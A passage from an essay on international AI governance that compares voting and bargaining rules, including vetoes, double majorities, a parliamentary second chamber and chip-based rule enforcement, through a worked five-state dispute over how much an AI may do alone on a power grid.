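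A shared danger would make a deal more likely but not fairer. If a race to superintelligence threatened all three states equally, their no-deal values would all fall by the same amount. The final shares would stay the same with equal weights, but Strong's would rise with weights by computing power, because it takes 85% of a larger gain. MIRI's researchers may be right that fear could lead Washington and Beijing to negotiate, but it wouldn't necessarily make them generous to Jakarta.

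### Who has to agree

The argument for limiting the talks to a few parties is that a ban on superintelligence needs the consent only of those who could build it. Tuvalu couldn't build it, so its signature wouldn't make anyone safer, and giving it a veto would add another way for the talks to fail. The two leading AI powers are the most likely to break a ban, so an agreement that satisfied them would remove most of the danger.

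The estimates in MIRI's proposal suggest that a deal between the United States and China alone would work only for a short time. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A two-state deal would therefore soon depend on states that had no part in writing it, and more states would be able to defect as training became cheaper.

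States that could never build a superintelligence could still have power because they could help somebody else build one. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and his network shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates both belonged to the NPT, and neither was trying to build a bomb. An AI developer could similarly look for a country with cheap electricity and a government that resents the treaty. If hosting such evasion reduced Strong's fallback from 0.40 to 0.20, Strong's share under equal weights would drop from 0.57 to 0.43.

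A government may reject a deal that would benefit it because it resents the terms. Under the computing-power weights, Large gets 0.10, twice its no-deal share, so a government that considered only its own gain would accept. But in laboratory games where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, people often reject less than about a fifth, even though both then get nothing. These results may not apply to governments, but there is a similar case in arms control. The NPT recognizes only the five states that had exploded a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. India refused to join partly because it saw the treaty as discriminatory, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

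The moral argument is that if a superintelligence might kill everyone, an Indonesian has as much at stake as an American. On Pogge's view that every person counts equally, the American's government has no better claim than the Indonesian's to decide how much risk is acceptable. A ban would also affect countries unequally, because those that already had strong models could keep using them, while the others could not train models as strong.

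Defenders of limited representation have a strong argument, because people without seats also gain if the world survives. Most would presumably prefer an unfair treaty that works to a fair one that never comes into force. That would justify accepting a veto for the United States and China if they insist, but not leaving everyone else without a vote. A rule could require both powers and a majority of the other parties to consent to each amendment. Neither power could then be outvoted, as Moscow was in 1946, and the other parties could refuse changes made at their expense. Decisions would be slower, though the technical body's power to act at once for 30 days in urgent cases would partly offset the delay.

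### Sharing the seats later

Another answer is to start with two countries and add others over time. Scher and colleagues outline six stages. The United States and China would first declare that neither would start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. Other countries could join using the same reporting forms. The United States and China would later lead talks on the full treaty while testing the verification methods on each other.

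This resembles the way earlier arms control grew, and it lets governments begin before they trust each other. But many of the procedures would be in place before most countries joined, and none of the six stages adds a seat on the Executive Council. The Council could add members only if both founders agreed.

Founders have often shared seats in the past. They have been much slower to share the power to block:

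| Body | What the founders shared | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Four more elected seats in 1965 | The five permanent members' vetoes |
| International Monetary Fund | The American share of votes fell from about a third to about 16.5% | The majority for key decisions rose from 80% to 85%, so the United States can still block them |
| Antarctic Treaty | Decision-making states rose from 12 to 29 | The original 12 keep their status even if they stop doing research there, unlike the newcomers |
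| IAEA Board | Membership rose from 23 to 35 | Reserved places for the most advanced states, now ten instead of five |

The European Union is a partial exception. In 1986 its 12 members agreed to pass most single-market laws by majority vote, so the founding states gave up vetoes they had used for decades. All the members gave up their vetoes together, and each gained a market that other countries' vetoes had been holding up. France, which had always had the same number of votes as Germany, later accepted a voting system that gives Germany more weight. The United States and China might make a similar exchange if each wanted rules that the other kept blocking, but neither would gain much from giving up its veto to third countries.

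A treaty could instead set a date on which the founders' privileges expire unless the other parties renew them. As with Facebook's 30% rule, bargaining power would then depend on what happens when nobody agrees, and the founders would need the other parties' votes. The NPT came close to this. It entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have granted a short extension and demanded progress on disarmament before the next one. Instead they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished that treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

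## One dispute decided under each way of seating

Suppose five states must decide how much an AI system may do on its own when it runs a power grid. Under a strict limit, a person must approve every action that could cut off more than a thousand homes. Under a loose limit, the AI may act first if a person can undo the action within an hour. State A has 100 million people, B has 40 million, and C, D and E have 10 million each. In A, 40% of people want the strict limit, and in each of the other states 55% do.

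The strict limit has 40 + 22 + (3 × 5.5) = 78.5 million supporters among 170 million people, or 46%, so it loses if each person has one vote. It wins four to one if each state has one vote and each government follows its own majority. More than half of the limit's supporters live in A, whose government votes against it.

The table applies the rules from earlier sections to the same opinions. The result for the ILO's rule is based on the assumption that every workers' delegate wants the strict limit and every employers' delegate opposes it.

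| Rule | For the strict limit | For the loose limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 46% | 54% | Loose |
| 1,000 people drawn by lot | 46% on average | 54% on average | Loose in more than 99 draws out of 100 |
| One person drawn by lot | 46% chance | 54% chance | Either |
| One vote per state | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Strict |
| Consensus of states | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | No limit |
| States weighted by population | 41% | 59% | Loose |
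| States weighted by square root of population | 61% | 39% | Strict |
| Vetoes for the two largest states | B | A | No limit |
| ILO delegations, two-thirds needed | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | No limit |
| Double majority: 55% of states with 65% of people | 80% of states, 41% of people | 20% of states, 59% of people | No limit |

Small changes in the votes would reverse some of these results. Under the ILO's rule, the strict limit needs 14 votes and gets 13. If one employers' federation abstained, perhaps because insurers and hospitals outnumbered AI developers among its members, the strict limit would pass with 13 of the 19 votes cast, or 68%. If seven million people in A switched to supporting the strict limit, it would win the popular vote with 85.5 million supporters. A's government would still vote against it, because only 47% of its people would be in favour.

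An online vote would be even less predictable. If people voted at the same rate as in Facebook's last vote, about 113,000 would take part, and the loose limit would lead by about 8,700 votes. Katoh won his ICANN seat by a larger margin after Japanese companies had urged their staff to register. Under Facebook's 30% rule, if fewer than 51 million people voted, whoever had organized the vote would decide.

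### When no limit passes

Four of the ten rules produce no limit. Each state could still pass its own law, but on a shared grid a mistake in A can black out B. Where no law applies, developers decide how much their systems may do alone. One Project, a campaign group, likewise writes in *How to Make AI*, its call for public control, that it is mostly companies that now decide what AI can and can't do. OpenAI, one of those companies, accepts that this should change, writing in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

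A careful developer might ask for human approval even if no rule required it, but one in a hurry might drop even the one-hour requirement. The people who voted for the loose limit would then get something looser than they wanted.

The fallback also affects bargaining, as it did between North and South. Suppose a third, middle limit requires a person's approval only for actions that could cut off a hospital or a waterworks. Everybody scores their preferred limit at 1, the opposite one at 0 and the middle one at 0.7. If the fallback is Dalrymple's imaginary lottery, with one ticket per person, the Nash solution is the middle limit. If each government holds one ticket and counts as one party in the bargaining, the solution is a 64% chance of the strict limit and a 36% chance of the middle one.

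Now replace the lottery with the real fallback, in which developers decide. Say this is worth 0 to people who want the strict limit and 0.9 to people who want the loose one. If every person is a party, the solution mixes the loose limit, with probability q, and the middle limit. The best q is the one that achieves

$$\max_q \; (0.7-0.7q)^{78.5}\,(0.3q-0.2)^{91.5}$$

with the numbers of people, in millions, as exponents. The answer is about 0.85. Every person still counts equally, but the people who can live without an agreement get nearly everything they want.

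Someone who wants a fairer result could therefore change the fallback instead of the seating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, describes a way to do this with AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-proof processor that blocks any computation outside the agreed rules. Major states or blocs would act as "approvers", and all of them would have to sign any new rules. The rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock if nobody renewed them.

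Requiring every signature protects each approver from abuse by the others, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk largely determine how much risk everyone runs. In the dispute, A would refuse to sign the strict limit. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules, so that one state can't shut everything down by refusing to sign. They also suggest that smaller states could form a bloc and act as one approver.

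Suppose the approvers are A, B and a bloc of C, D and E, and that the old rules don't limit what the AI may do alone. Extending those rules takes two of the three signatures. If B and the bloc refuse, every chip in all five states locks when the rules expire, including A's, so A would have a strong reason to accept the middle limit.

Aarne and Petrie warn that two approvers who can block the system over safety could do the same over anything else, such as a demand that A share its technology. Chips like these are also still a proposal, and the five states would have to agree on the approvers before installing them.

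### Double majorities

Under a double majority like the EU's, neither the small states nor the large ones can decide alone, but deadlock is more likely. In this dispute, enough states support the strict limit, but they have too few people. The loose limit has the support of too few states and too few people, so neither limit passes.

The table applies only the two main thresholds of the EU's voting rule. Under the full rule, the strict limit would pass. Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* explains that the population threshold does not apply if fewer than four member states vote against a proposal. Even when only some members take part in a vote, blocking a proposal takes the smallest number of states that represent over 35% of the participants' people, plus one more, so A would need an ally despite having 59% of the people.

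The EU has this clause to stop a few large states from blocking proposals together, according to Poptcheva and Devaney (2014). The clause reduces deadlock, but it lets the strict limit pass against the wishes of 54% of the people. It would also make small states' votes very valuable to A. If E voted with A, the other three would make up 60% of the states but only 35% of the people, and the strict limit would fail. A might buy E's vote cheaply with a loan or a new power line.

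At least one recent proposal for AI uses a double majority. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note from Forethought, outlines a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Decisions on what the AI should aim for would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding states, all rich democracies. These decisions would cover the fundamental parts of a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, so they come close to writing a global AI specification.

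This would stop the United States from choosing the AI's aims alone, but the other members couldn't choose them without it, since together they would have at most 48% of the votes. If A had 52% of the votes in the dispute, the strict limit would get too few votes and the loose limit would have the support of too few states. Forethought concedes that the membership is "unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give several governments real influence.

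Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) rejects both one country, one vote and one person, one vote. Under the first, it says, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, though only a little over 60 UN members would. Under the second, the country that grew fastest could seize control, because advanced AI might make it possible to create people quickly, including digital ones. The paper proposes fixing each country's weight in advance, but admits that the weights could become badly out of proportion over time.

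Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, describes another way of trying to limit deadlock. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States helped to found in the 1960s, at first required American votes plus 12.5% from other members for important decisions. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5% was enough. A falling threshold guarantees a decision eventually, but whoever chooses which thresholds fall, and how far, may also decide which proposal wins. In the dispute, the strict limit would pass if the population threshold fell from 65% to 40%. The loose limit would pass instead if the population threshold fell only to 55% and the states' threshold fell from 55% to 20%.

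The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, groups the states on its Council into blocs with similar interests. A decision needs two-thirds of the Council, and a majority in any one bloc can stop it. This protects a minority with a distinctive interest even if its members have small populations. An AI body might have one bloc for states whose companies build the models and another for states that only buy them. But if all the developers were in A, A would be the only member of its bloc and would have a veto.

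### Two chambers

Under a double majority, a government still casts one vote on behalf of all its people. The 40 million people in A who want the strict limit add weight to their government's vote against it, because they count toward A's population. A second chamber with seats for individual representatives would give them their own delegates.

In *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018), the campaigner Andreas Bummel proposed adding a second chamber to the UN, a World Parliamentary Assembly of up to 800 members elected by voters or national parliaments. Each state would get two seats, and the rest would go to states by population. The General Assembly would keep one vote per state. Binding laws would need a three-quarters or four-fifths majority in both chambers, and would then take effect unless a quarter of national parliaments objected within nine months.

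Bummel's seat formula is a compromise. If seats were proportional to population, China would have about 20% of them and India about 17%, according to the Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?*. Under Bummel's formula, China would get 10.6%, India 9.3% and the United States 2.6%, while the 128 smallest states together would get 36%.

Suppose each of the five states gets two seats plus one per million people. A has 102 seats, B has 42, and C, D and E have 12 each, for a total of 180. If the delegates mirror their voters, about 84 of them support the strict limit and 96 the loose one. The delegates therefore reject the strict limit, while the governments reject the loose one.

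But the middle limit could pass. It would need three-quarters of the delegates, or 135, so the 84 who want the strict limit would need 51 of the other 96, many of whom might prefer a middle limit to none. In the other chamber, the governments of B, C, D and E would be enough, and A's parliament, as one of five, could not stop the law alone. Delegates from A who want the strict limit could work openly with delegates from B, but officials representing A's government could not.

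The second chamber adds another problem, because nearly three-quarters of humanity live in autocracies. Bummel expects each state's two basic seats to go to the governing party and the leading opposition party, but some states have no real opposition. He suggests that delegates might vote in secret to protect them from their governments. Voters then couldn't check how their delegates had voted, and accountability to voters is the main advantage of an elected chamber over a random sample.

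Bummel's legislature could also bind a large state that had voted against a law. This is a strength if the state is being reckless, but it would give A a reason never to join. Creating the legislature would take an amendment to the UN Charter, which the United States alone could block. Bummel argues that the permanent members of the Security Council would find it hard to resist the amendment once most other countries had agreed. That looks optimistic, given the American rejection of global control over AI.

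As a first step, the General Assembly could create an advisory parliamentary assembly by a simple majority, and no state could veto it. *World Parliamentary Assembly*, a book chapter, proposes an interim assembly that would advise the General Assembly as a kind of second chamber. According to Democracy Without Borders, a draft "Second UN Charter" would place a Parliamentary Assembly beside a stronger General Assembly. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly reports in *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* that a 2026 civil-society declaration asked governments to consider the idea, and that New Zealand's former prime minister Helen Clark was "attracted" by it.

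Advisory assemblies of parliamentarians already work on AI. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, urged states to sign the convention on AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, co-hosted an event on parliamentary oversight at July's UN dialogue in Geneva (IPU, 2026). Such bodies can bring opposition politicians into the discussion, which a meeting of diplomats rarely does, but neither of these two can pass a limit on AI.

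### Protections outside the vote

Another hybrid design bars any majority from deciding certain questions and leaves the rest to voting or bargaining. In Bummel's model, the founding charter would make basic human rights binding on the world organization. The International Court of Justice could annul any law that violated them, even one that both chambers had passed by a four-fifths majority. Dalrymple's rule that no one may end up worse off than before has a similar purpose.

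The red-lines letter of September 2025 suggests a core for AI. IPU's *Extreme risks from AI* describes the letter's demand as categorical prohibitions on what an AI system may be built or used to do. In this dispute, the core might require that a person can always switch the system off and restore the power by hand. The five states would then argue only about which actions need approval in advance.

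A core also improves the fallback if it applies even when the parties agree on nothing else. Suppose running the grid with only the core rule is worth 0.4 to people who want the strict limit and 0.5 to those who want the loose one. With every person as a party, the Nash solution then moves from a probable loose limit back to the middle limit.

Aarne and Petrie propose a core of permanent baseline rules for a different purpose, and compare this core to a bill of rights. When the normal rules on a chip expired, the chip could fall back on the baseline instead of locking. The baseline would be stricter than the normal rules but would always allow sufficiently small computations, so no majority could use the chips to censor small AI models. States might then accept majority voting more readily, because a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie expect the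 baseline to be too difficult to build into the first such chips, and think major states would still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

This core, which protects people from the rule-makers, could conflict with the red lines, which protect people from AI. As algorithms improve, a computation small enough to be protected today may become dangerous. Nobody could respond if the protection can't be changed, but if a supermajority can change it, the users of small models have less protection than they thought.

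A *ratchet*, a rule that Aarne and Petrie discuss, would cause similar trouble. It allows later changes only if they make the requirements more permissive. The five states could start with the strict limit and loosen it as they learned which actions were safe. This suits a new and poorly understood technology, and it would prevent later majorities from adding abusive rules. But if the AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the states could not tighten the limit again. A would also have to accept the strict limit at the start, which it has refused to do under most of the other rules.

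The hardest part is deciding what belongs in the core. People who want the strict limit could argue that human approval is a basic protection. If they succeeded, the limit would be adopted with the support of 46% of the people, and no later vote could reverse it. Their opponents would answer that requiring approval in advance is a trade-off between safety and speed, like any other question about a power grid.

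IPU offers a reason to involve elected representatives even in the prohibitions, since the limit of acceptable risk is a judgement about what a society will accept. A parliament could help to write the core and then give up the power to change it by an ordinary vote. Judges would still have to interpret the text, and Bummel would have each chamber elect half of them by a two-thirds majority. In the five states, the governments that want the strict limit could fill their chamber's half without A. Neither side has two-thirds of the delegates, so the two sides would have to compromise over the other half.
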